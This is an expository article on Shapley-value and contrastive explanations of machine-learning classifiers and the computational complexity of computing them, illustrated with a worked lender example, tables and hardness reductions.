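# Shapley values and contrastive explanations of classifiers, and what they cost to compute for different models

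## The two kinds of explanation and how their cost is measured

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "accept" or "reject" for a loan application. The input is a list of features, such as income, age or the brightness of one pixel. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a training procedure sets the model's parameters. A large model can have billions of parameters, and nobody can read them and tell why the model made a particular decision. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions.

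Two especially common ways to explain a classifier's decision are Shapley values and contrastive explanations. Shapley values assign each feature a share of the credit for the decision. A contrastive explanation identifies a smallest change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Because both have exact definitions, computer scientists can prove theorems about how much computation they require, which depends heavily on the kind of model. For some models, both can be computed exactly and quickly, and for some, only one can. For others, a fast method would disprove conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

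Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady income ($x_1$), owns a home ($x_2$) and has a guarantor ($x_3$). It accepts an applicant if $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$). One applicant has all three, so her input is (1,1,1) and the classifier accepts her. She might ask how much each feature counted towards the acceptance, and what would have had to differ for the lender to turn her down. In this example, each feature equals 1 for half of all applicants, independently of the other two, so the eight possible inputs are equally likely.

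### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among players who had contributed unequally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, treating the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Their paper had over 29,000 citations according to van Batenburg (2025), *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

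The rule needs a value function $v$, which gives each set $S$ of features a number $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. For the lender, $v(S)$ is the probability of acceptance. Three of the eight possible inputs are accepted, so $v(\emptyset)=3/8$. If only $x_1=1$ is known, acceptance still requires $x_2$ OR $x_3$, which holds with probability 3/4, so $v(\{1\})=3/4$. If only $x_2=1$ is known, the OR condition is met and acceptance depends on $x_1$, so $v(\{2\})=1/2$. For the same reason, $v(\{3\})=1/2$. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} guarantee acceptance, so each has value 1, as does the set of all three features. The pair {2,3} has value 1/2 because acceptance still depends on $x_1$.

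Now reveal the applicant's features one at a time and record how far each one moves the probability. Three features allow six orders.

| Order of revealing | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds | $x_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average of its column: 11/24 for $x_1$, and 1/12 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The usual formula, for $n$ features, groups the orders by the set $S$ of features that come before feature $i$:

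$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. For $x_1$ the sum is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac38+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{24}$.

Evaluating the formula directly takes exponential time for two reasons. The sum runs over $2^{n-1}$ sets, more than half a million for 20 features, and each $v(S)$ is an average over as many as $2^n$ inputs. A fast exact algorithm has to avoid both enumerations, which requires some structure in the model.

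The case for dividing the credit this way rests on axioms. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus $v(\emptyset)$. In the example, 11/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/8 = 1 − 3/8. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one model as in another, its score in the first model is at least as high. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that, for cooperative games, only the Shapley value satisfies the counterparts of local accuracy, symmetry and consistency.

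Lundberg and Lee thought that symmetry was redundant given consistency. Van Batenburg shows that consistency does not imply symmetry, using a rule that always reveals the features in the same order. The last row of the table shows such a rule, which assigns 1/2 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 1/8 to $x_3$. These attributions add up to 5/8, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contributions rise. Yet $x_2$ and $x_3$ receive different attributions even though they play identical roles in the classifier. Averaging over all orders restores symmetry but multiplies the computation required.

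The axioms determine how to divide a given $v$, but they don't define "the output when only $S$ is known". Researchers use three main definitions. In these, $x$ is the applicant's input, $D$ is the data distribution, and $(x_S,z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes its values from $x$ on the features in $S$ and from $z$ on the rest.

- Baseline SHAP sets the unknown features to a fixed reference input $b$: $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$. For images the reference is often black, so that unknown regions of the picture go dark.
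- Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional SHAP draws them from those cases in the data that match the known ones: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$.

When the features are independent, the interventional and conditional definitions coincide, and both give the scores above. They can differ when features are dependent. Suppose that in another population everyone with a steady income owns a home and nobody else does, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, while $x_3$ remains an independent coin flip. Then $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the conditional value $v(\{2\})$ rises to 1, while the interventional value stays at 1/2.

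| Value function and population | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0,0) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Interventional or conditional, independent features | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| Interventional, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
| Conditional, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier and the applicant are the same in all four rows. In the last row, home ownership has the same score as income because it carries the same information, and the guarantor has a score of zero because a guarantor never changes an outcome in that population. Someone who wants to know how the lender's rule works would probably prefer the interventional scores, while there is reason to prefer the conditional scores for learning what each fact reveals about the outcome. The choice also affects how hard the scores are to compute.

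### Contrastive, counterfactual and sufficient reasons

What would have had to differ is a question about single inputs, and answering it requires no probabilities. A set $Y$ of features is a contrastive reason for a decision if some change to the features in $Y$, with all the others held at their present values, changes the decision. In symbols, following Marques-Silva (2022), *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, $Y$ is a contrastive reason if

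$$\exists z:\quad z_i=x_i\ \text{ for all } i\notin Y,\quad\text{and}\quad f(z)\neq f(x).$$

Removing the applicant's income makes the lender reject her, so {1} is a contrastive reason. Removing only her home changes nothing because she still has a guarantor, but removing both her home and her guarantor leads to rejection, so {2,3} is another. Any larger set that contains one of these also meets the definition, so the reasons of interest are the subset-minimal ones, which stop being contrastive reasons if any feature is dropped. Here they are {1} and {2,3}.

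A subset-minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. The set {2,3} is subset-minimal, but {1} has fewer members. One can find a subset-minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still a contrastive reason. This takes only $n$ tests, though each may take a lot of computation. The result depends on the order in which features are dropped. Dropping feature 1 first leads to {2,3}, while dropping feature 2 first leads to {1}. The smallest reason can be harder to find, because one may have to compare a great many subset-minimal reasons to be sure of it.

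A contrastive reason lists features, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the altered input itself. With yes/no features the two amount to nearly the same thing. With a numerical feature they do not: "your income" is a contrastive reason, and "an income of 31,000 instead of 28,000" is a counterfactual. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without opening up the model. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give the standard version as a constrained problem, which is to find the cheapest $z$ that lands in the desired class $y'$:

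$$\min_{z}\ \theta(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z)=y'.$$

Here $\theta$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $z$. Wachter and colleagues folded the two demands into a single quantity, with a loss $\ell$ that penalizes the wrong class and a weight $\lambda>0$ on the cost:

$$\min_{z}\ \ell(f(z),y')+\lambda\,\theta(x,z).$$

Let $\theta$ be the number of changed features, and let $\ell$ be 1 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one. Leaving the applicant as she is then scores 1, the altered input (0,1,1) scores $\lambda$, and (1,0,0) scores $2\lambda$. For $\lambda$ below 1, the best choice is (0,1,1). For $\lambda$ above 1, the best choice is to change nothing, which gives no explanation. The result depends on the cost function as well as on the weight $\lambda$. If changing income has cost 5 and changing either of the other features has cost 1, the lowest-cost counterfactual becomes (1,0,0).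 Neither formula includes a causal model, so (0,1,1) describes a person who loses her income but keeps her home and guarantor, whether or not that is realistic.

When the model is differentiable, software can use gradient descent to search for a minimum of the weighted form. Artelt and colleagues call this approach extremely popular, but note that existing methods usually return some input with the desired class and cannot guarantee that it is the one requiring the smallest change. Complexity theory is useful here because it can show when no fast method can provide that guarantee.

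For this purpose, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn the search into a yes/no problem called minimum change required. The input is a model, an instance $x$ and a number $k$, and the question is whether changing at most $k$ features of $x$ can alter the decision. For the applicant, the answer is no at $k=0$ and yes at $k=1$. Raising $k$ one step at a time until the answer is yes gives the size of the smallest change. If the yes/no problem is hard, so is finding the smallest change.

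The opposite notion is a set of features that settles the matter. A set $X$ is a sufficient reason if the present values of its features fix the decision whatever the other features are:

$$\forall z:\quad \text{if } z_i=x_i\ \text{ for all } i\in X,\ \text{ then } f(z)=f(x).$$

Income and a home are enough to get the loan with or without a guarantor, and income and a guarantor are enough with or without a home. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {1,2} and {1,3}. Subset-minimal sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or prime-implicant explanations.

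The two families determine each other. If $X$ is sufficient, changing only features outside $X$ cannot alter the decision, so $X$ shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason. By the same argument, the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using a result from the 1980s by Raymond Reiter on diagnosing faults in systems. In the example, {1,2} shares feature 1 with {1} and feature 2 with {2,3}, and it needs both features to share one with each set. For a rejected applicant with input (0,0,0),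 the sets swap roles, with {1} and {2,3} as the sufficient reasons for the rejection and {1,2} and {1,3} as the changes that would reverse it.

It follows that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive reason, and that a complete list of one kind yields a complete list of the other. These lists can, however, be exponentially long.

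The link with Shapley values is looser. Ignatiev and colleagues found that contrastive explanations correlated strongly with the output of the SHAP software in their experiments. The lender's classifier fits this pattern, since $x_1$ has the highest score and forms a contrastive reason by itself. But in the population where income and home ownership always agree, the guarantor has a conditional score of 0 even though it belongs to the contrastive reason {2,3}. That reason depends on the input (1,0,0), which never occurs in that population but still counts because the logical definitions include every possible input, however improbable.

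### Complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists consider a problem tractable if such an algorithm solves it. Trying every input to a classifier takes more than polynomial time. Three yes/no features give 8 inputs, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$. The standard complexity classes sort problems by what one would need to avoid such a search, and each corresponds to a question about the lender.

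We can decide whether the classifier accepts (1,1,1) by evaluating the rule, and we can do the same for trees, formulas and neural networks. This problem is in P, the class of yes/no problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

The altered input (0,1,1) is a short proof that changing one feature can alter the decision, and anyone can check it by running the classifier on that input. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Minimum change required is therefore in NP for any model that is quick to evaluate, though finding a proof may still be difficult.

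*Are the applicant's home and guarantor enough on their own to secure the loan?* This time a "no" answer has a short proof, the input (0,1,1), which keeps both features and is rejected. A proof of "yes" would have to cover every way of filling in the remaining features, two here and $2^{98}$ if the classifier had a hundred features. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly.

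*Is there a set of at most two features that guarantees the loan?* Checking a proposed set, such as {1,2}, is itself a coNP problem. The question has the form "there is a set such that, for all completions, ...", and problems of that form make up Sigma-2, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues equivalently define Sigma-2 as the class of problems that would be in NP if every NP question could be answered instantly.

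The classifier accepts three of the eight inputs. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of functions that count the proofs of an NP problem, and the standard example is counting the inputs that make a logical formula true. Barceló and colleagues use a version called counting completions, which fixes the values of some features and counts the accepted ways to fill in the rest. With $x_1=1$ fixed, the classifier accepts three of the four completions, so $v(\{1\})=3/4$. When the features are uniform and independent, every $v(S)$ is such a count divided by $2^{n-|S|}$, so a Shapley value is a weighted sum of counts.

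Counting is at least as hard as everything else on this list. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast method for #P would give one for the entire polynomial hierarchy, including NP, coNP and Sigma-2. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) restates this theorem.

Proofs of hardness work by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a fast method for B, plus a little translation, would give a fast method for A. B is then at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. #P-hardness is defined the same way, with the counting problems in #P in place of the problems in NP.

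Minimum change required is NP-hard for classifiers written as logical formulas, because a fast program for it would also solve satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of whether any input makes a given formula true. To test a formula with $n$ features, we first evaluate it on the all-zeros input (0,…,0). If the result is true, the formula is satisfiable. If the result is false, we use the program to check whether changing at most $n$ features of that input would change the result, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

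Local accuracy gives a similar argument for Shapley values. With uniform independent features, the scores sum to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the number of accepted inputs divided by $2^n$. Hence

$$\text{number of accepted inputs}=2^n\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Bigr),$$

which for the lender is 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3. Anyone who can compute all the scores quickly can count quickly. For models where counting is #P-hard, computing the Shapley values is therefore #P-hard as well.

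"Polynomial" always means polynomial in the size of the input, and for these problems most of the input is the written description of the model. The lender's rule can be written in several ways.

| Form | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Formula | $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) |
| Decision tree | Test $x_1$ and reject if it is 0; otherwise test $x_2$ and accept if it is 1; otherwise test $x_3$ and accept only if it is 1 |
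| Weighted threshold | Accept if $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge 3$ |
| Neural network | Compute $h=\max(0,\,1-x_2-x_3)$ and accept if $x_1-h\ge 1$ |

All four agree on all eight inputs, so the applicant's Shapley values and contrastive reasons are the same in each. How hard these explanations are to compute depends on the form of the function as well as the function itself. The form hardly matters at this size, but it can matter enormously at larger sizes. Take the rule "accept if at least 51 of 101 features equal 1". As a weighted threshold it fits on one line. In a decision tree, every path must test at least 51 features before the outcome is certain, so the tree has at least $2^{51}$ leaves, about two thousand trillion. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of a tree therefore doesn't help someone who has the rule as a threshold, because the equivalent tree is too large. A full table of all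 $2^n$ decisions makes every question in this section easy relative to the table's length, but only because that length is already exponential in $n$.

The same convention applies to numbers. Barceló and colleagues measure a network by the digits needed to write its weights. A weight of one million takes 20 binary digits, so an algorithm that needs a million steps to handle it takes time exponential in the weight's length.

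### Worst cases and unproved conjectures

A hardness theorem concerns a whole class of models. If minimum change required is NP-hard for a class, then no algorithm is both fast and correct on every model in it, assuming P ≠ NP. The reduction used to prove the theorem may produce very peculiar models, and the models people train may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among the limitations of their results. Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that NP-hard problems are out of reach in practice, since modern satisfiability solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. This is good evidence about contrastive and sufficient reasons, which involve searching for a single input, but weaker evidence about Shapley values, which require counting. In the same survey, Marques-Silva calls the complexity of computing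 Shapley values exactly "unwieldy".

The theorems are also conditional, because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow confirmed on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity). He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If P did equal NP, coNP and Sigma-2 would also equal P, and the hardness results for contrastive and sufficient reasons would no longer rule out polynomial-time algorithms. The results for Shapley values might still do so, because nobody knows whether P = NP would make counting easy. But they are conditional too, since nobody has proved that #P functions lack polynomial-time algorithms.

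That autumn, Aaronson's figure had fallen from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then risen to 96% when they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The second result shows that computing the permanent, a function of a matrix, takes more than polynomially many operations if only additions and multiplications are allowed. The permanent is as hard to compute as any counting problem in #P, but other kinds of algorithms might still compute it efficiently, so the result doesn't settle whether counting is hard.

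The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that satisfiability for formulas built from three-variable clauses needs time that grows like $c^n$ for some fixed $c$ above 1. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $c^n$ for every such $c$, and which also counts the solutions. Problems described as NP-hard or #P-hard may therefore take less than fully exponential time, even if they take more than polynomial time. This has had no practical effect so far. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in the same month with a different algorithm, and Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from that algorithm's parameters that even the faster of its two versions is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

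## Shapley values with independent and with correlated features

The Shapley values of a decision sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output, so anyone who can compute all of them can also compute that average. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the reverse also holds when the features are independent. For any model with discrete features, a fast exact method for computing either Shapley values or expected outputs under product distributions, in which all features are independent, yields a fast exact method for computing the other.

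When features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, so it is enough to analyze the average. Both problems take polynomial time for decision trees and linear regression, and both are #P-hard for logical formulas and logistic regression. When features are correlated, this equivalence no longer holds, and whether a fast algorithm exists can depend on the choice of value function.

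### Independent features

Local accuracy settles the easy direction. For the other, suppose we can compute the average of $f$ under any product distribution we like, and want the Shapley values. The formula for $\phi_i$ weights each set only by its size, so we don't need every $v(S)$ separately. It is enough to know the totals

$$v_k=\sum_{|S|=k}v(S).$$

For the lender these are $v_0=3/8$, $v_1=3/4+1/2+1/2=7/4$, $v_2=1+1+1/2=5/2$ and $v_3=1$.

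Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ has the same value as in the applicant's input. Pick a number $z>0$, replace every $p_i$ by $(p_i+z)/(1+z)$, and write $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ for the model's average under these new probabilities. Then

$$v_0+v_1z+v_2z^2+\dots+v_nz^n=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f].$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this by writing out both sides and swapping the order of two sums. It can also be derived with less algebra from a random experiment. For each feature, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability $z/(1+z)$. If it lands heads, the feature takes the applicant's value, and otherwise we draw its value from the population. We call the set of features that came up heads $S$. Each set of size $k$ has probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$, and the average output for that set is $v(S)$. The overall average is therefore the left-hand side divided by $(1+z)^n$.

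Now look at one feature at a time. It ends up with the applicant's value either by heads or by tails and a lucky draw, which has probability

$$\frac{z}{1+z}+\frac{1}{1+z}\,p_i=\frac{p_i+z}{1+z},$$

independently of the other features. So the overall average is also $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$, which proves the identity.

The left-hand side is a polynomial in $z$ of degree $n$, and $n+1$ points determine such a polynomial. For the lender, every probability starts at 1/2. If each feature equals 1 with probability $p$, the probability of acceptance is $p^2(2-p)$, and four averages are enough to determine the polynomial.

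| $z$ | New probability | Average output | Average times $(1+z)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 45/64 | 45/8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 175/216 | 175/8 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 441/512 | 441/8 |

The only cubic through the four values in the last column is

$$\tfrac38+\tfrac74z+\tfrac52z^2+z^3,$$

whose coefficients are the totals above. In general, recovering the coefficients means solving $n+1$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps.

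To get the score of a single feature, we run the procedure twice on the remaining features. For $x_1$, the first run fixes $x_1$ at the applicant's value and gives the totals of $v(S\cup\{1\})$ over sets $S$ that exclude feature 1. These are 3/4, 2 and 1 for sets $S$ of size 0, 1 and 2. The second run leaves $x_1$ at its original probability and gives the totals of $v(S)$ over the same sets, which are 3/8, 1 and 1/2. The differences are 3/8, 1 and 1/2. We multiply them by the Shapley weights for the three sizes (1/3, 1/6 and 1/3) and add the results, which gives 11/24 again.

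Each feature needs $2n$ averages, so a model with 20 features needs only 800 averages for all its scores. The procedure changes the probabilities but not the model, so the theorem applies to any model, whatever its internal structure. Because the probabilities change, a method that averages only under the uniform distribution isn't enough.

The theorem concerns exact computation, and recovering coefficients from approximate averages magnifies the errors. In the table, an error of 0.01 in the last average shifts the coefficient of $z^3$ by about 0.11, and the magnification grows quickly with the number of features. For formulas that are ORs of ANDs, a fast randomized algorithm can estimate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage. But *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (Kara, Olteanu and Suciu, 2023) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, SHAP scores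 have no such approximation scheme even for a very simple subclass of these formulas.

### From Shapley values to the smallest change

A different choice of probabilities links Shapley values to contrastive explanations. Take a yes/no classifier on binary features. Start from the input $x$ and flip each feature independently with probability $z/(1+z)$. An input that differs from $x$ in exactly $d$ features then comes up with probability $z^d/(1+z)^n$. If $A_d$ is the number of accepted inputs at distance $d$, the average output after flipping satisfies

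$$A_0+A_1z+A_2z^2+\dots+A_nz^n=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flip}}[f].$$

The flips are independent, so this is another average under a product distribution, and we can recover all the counts by computing it at $n+1$ values of $z$. There are $\binom nd$ inputs at distance $d$. The size of the smallest change that reverses the decision is the smallest $d$ with $A_d<\binom nd$ if the classifier accepts $x$, or with $A_d>0$ if it rejects $x$.

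For the lender's applicant, each feature keeps the value 1 with probability $q=1/(1+z)$, and the right-hand side is $(1+z)^3q^2(2-q)=1+2z$. The lender therefore accepts 1, 2, 0 and 0 inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since it accepts only two of the three inputs at distance 1, flipping a single feature can lose the applicant the loan.

We can also use the same averages to find which features to change. We go through the features in turn, hold each one at its present value by setting its flip probability to zero, and recompute the smallest distance. If the distance stays the same, we keep the feature fixed from then on, and if it grows, we release the feature. The released features form a smallest change. For the applicant, holding income fixed raises the distance from 1 to 2, so we release income, while holding the other two features fixed doesn't change the distance.

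Unequal costs need only a small adjustment if they are small whole numbers. If flipping feature $i$ has cost $c_i$, we flip it with odds of $z^{c_i}$ to 1, so the exponent of $z$ in each term is the total cost of the flips. If income has cost 5 and every other feature has cost 1, the rejected inputs give $z^2+z^5+2z^6+z^7$. The lowest exponent is 2, so the minimum cost of reaching a rejected input is 2.

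So if exact Shapley values are tractable for a class of yes/no classifiers under all product distributions, minimum change required is tractable too, and if minimum change required is NP-hard, so is computing exact Shapley values under product distributions. Artelt and colleagues note the general principle that counting the nearby inputs with a different decision is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because for weighted thresholds the smallest change is easy to find but counting accepted inputs is #P-hard.

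Kara and colleagues use a similar argument to count accepted inputs by their number of ones. They study the value function that sets the features in $S$ to 1 and the rest to 0, which is baseline SHAP for the input (1,…,1) and the reference (0,…,0). This function has no probabilities to vary, so they change the model instead, replacing each feature with an OR of $\ell$ new ones. An OR of $\ell$ features is true for $2^\ell-1$ of their $2^\ell$ settings, so each accepted input with $k$ ones becomes $(2^\ell-1)^k$ accepted inputs of the larger model. The lender accepts two inputs with two ones and one input with three. For $\ell=2$, this gives $2\cdot3^2+3^3=45$ accepted inputs out of 64, the same fraction as in the table above. Repeating the count for different values of $\ell$ determines how many of the original accepted inputs have each number of ones.

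They conclude that, for any class of Boolean functions that allows this replacement, computing these Shapley values is exactly as hard as counting accepted inputs. Baseline SHAP can therefore be #P-hard for logical formulas, even though its definition involves no distribution.

### Correlated features

With correlated features, conditional SHAP can be hard to compute even for a model that just outputs the value of a single feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues first prove this for naive Bayes distributions, in which one feature, the parent, influences all the others, which are independent of each other once the parent's value is known.

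Suppose a lender accepts exactly the applicants with a steady income, $f(x)=x_0$, and income is the parent of $n$ other features, such as owning a home. The average output is just the share of people with an income. Even a single $v(S)$ is easy. If $S$ contains income, $v(S)=1$. If it doesn't, each known feature is a piece of evidence about income, and Bayes' rule combines the evidence by adding up log-odds:

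$$v(S)=\sigma\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the log-odds of having an income before any evidence, and $w_i$ is the strength of the evidence from feature $i$. The Shapley value of income is 1 minus a weighted average of $v(S)$ over all sets $S$ of the other features. If the features were independent, all the $w_i$ would be zero and every set would give the same value. With correlation, there are up to $2^n$ different sums inside $\sigma$, which can encode a hard problem.

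The hard problem is number partitioning, which asks whether a list of whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ with total $2c$ splits into two groups with equal sums. Van den Broeck and colleagues set $w_i=mk_i$ and $w_0=-m(c+\tfrac12)$ for a large $m$, so that $v(S)$ is close to 1 if the numbers in $S$ sum to more than $c$, and close to 0 otherwise. Each set has the same Shapley weight as its complement. If one of the two sums to more than $c$, the other sums to less, and their values of $v$ add up to about 1. If this happens for every such pair, income has a score of about 1/2. In an equal split, both groups sum to exactly $c$, so both values are about 0 and the score rises. For example, as $m$ grows, the score approaches 1/2 for the list 1, 1, 4, which has no equal split, and 7/12 for the list 1, 1, 2, which has one. Deciding whether the score exceeds a threshold just above 1/2 therefore solves number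 partitioning, which is NP-complete.

The proof does not rule out a useful approximation, because the rise in the score can be too small to matter to anyone reading an explanation. For 20 numbers whose only equal split has ten on each side, it is about one four-millionth. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) describes the usual approximation, which samples orders of the features at random and averages the contributions. An error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and under naive Bayes each contribution is quick to compute.

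The construction also uses extreme probabilities. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and writing odds of $e^{mk_i}$ as ordinary fractions would then take exponentially many digits. The reduction works if the distribution is specified by log-odds, but it doesn't show hardness for naive Bayes models whose probabilities are written as fractions of ordinary length.

The second hardness result avoids this problem because its distribution is a table of zeros and ones. An empirical distribution gives equal probability to each record in a dataset. Suppose the lender has four records and its model accepts only existing customers.

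| Person | Customer | Income | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One pass through the records is enough to compute the average output, which is 1/4, or any single $v(S)$. For a set $S$ that leaves out customer status, let $g(S)$ be the number of records that match the applicant on every feature in $S$. Only one of them is a customer, so $v(S)=1/g(S)$. If $S$ includes customer status, $v(S)=1$. The score for customer status is therefore 1 minus a weighted average of $1/g(S)$, or 1 − 25/48 = 23/48.

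With many columns, the difficulty is finding out how many sets $S$ match one record, how many match two, and so on. To see why this is hard, give each record $r$ a variable $U_r$ and each column $j$ a variable $V_j$ (leaving out the customer column), and write the clause $U_r$ OR $V_j$ wherever record $r$ differs from the applicant in column $j$. Join all the clauses with AND. Now take any assignment, and let $S$ be the columns whose variables are false and $T$ the records whose variables are false. The formula is true exactly when every record in $T$ matches the applicant on all of $S$. For each $S$, there are $2^{g(S)}$ choices of $T$, so the number of satisfying assignments is

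$$\sum_S2^{g(S)}=16+3\cdot8+3\cdot4+2=54.$$

Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues recover this count from Shapley values. They add $\Gamma$ records that match the applicant on all the columns in question, which turns $1/g(S)$ into $1/(g(S)+\Gamma)$. Different values of $\Gamma$ give different linear equations for the number of sets with each value of $g(S)$. Extra columns, some filled with ones and some with zeros, separate the sets by size. Conditional SHAP on an empirical dataset is therefore #P-hard, even for a model that depends on one feature.

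Restricting the model class does not avoid this hardness, because decision trees, linear regressions and practically every other useful class include models that depend on only one feature. So no polynomial-time algorithm for trees, including TreeSHAP, can compute exact conditional scores on every dataset unless #P-hard counting problems can be solved in polynomial time.

In both proofs, the difficulty comes from division. A conditional value is the probability-weighted sum of outputs over inputs that match the applicant on $S$, divided by the probability of a match. With independent features, the denominator is a product with one factor for each feature in $S$, and these cancel with the same factors in the numerator. Under naive Bayes, the denominator is a sum of two products, one for each value of the parent, and nothing cancels. In a dataset, the denominator is the number of matching records,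 which can vary irregularly from one choice of $S$ to the next.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, proved that conditional SHAP takes polynomial time for decision trees even when features are correlated, provided they form a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, each feature depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it, as an applicant's employment status in successive years might. Once a feature's value is known, the features before it are independent of those after it. The quotient therefore splits into one factor for each gap between known features, and an algorithm can sum over all sets by moving along the chain.

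Companeetz and colleagues keep the conditional value function but average over fewer feature orders. They use asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the parent in a naive Bayes distribution causes the other features, every permitted order starts with the parent, and the other features are independent once its value is known. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time under naive Bayes for exactly those model families whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time under product distributions.

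Asymmetric Shapley values do not satisfy the symmetry axiom. In the population where income and home ownership always agree, the original lender's applicant has conditional scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 0. If income causes home ownership, her asymmetric scores are 1/2, 0 and 0. These may better explain how the outcome came about, but they depend on knowing the direction of causation, which may not be possible to determine from the data alone.

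### The cost of each value function

Interventional and baseline SHAP involve no conditioning, so they avoid the division. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study how much this helps in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They vary the value function, the class of models, the distribution of the data, and whether the scores explain one decision (local) or are averaged over the whole population (global). Each combination is a separate computational problem. Their most general distributions are hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes step by step and each feature depends on the current state.

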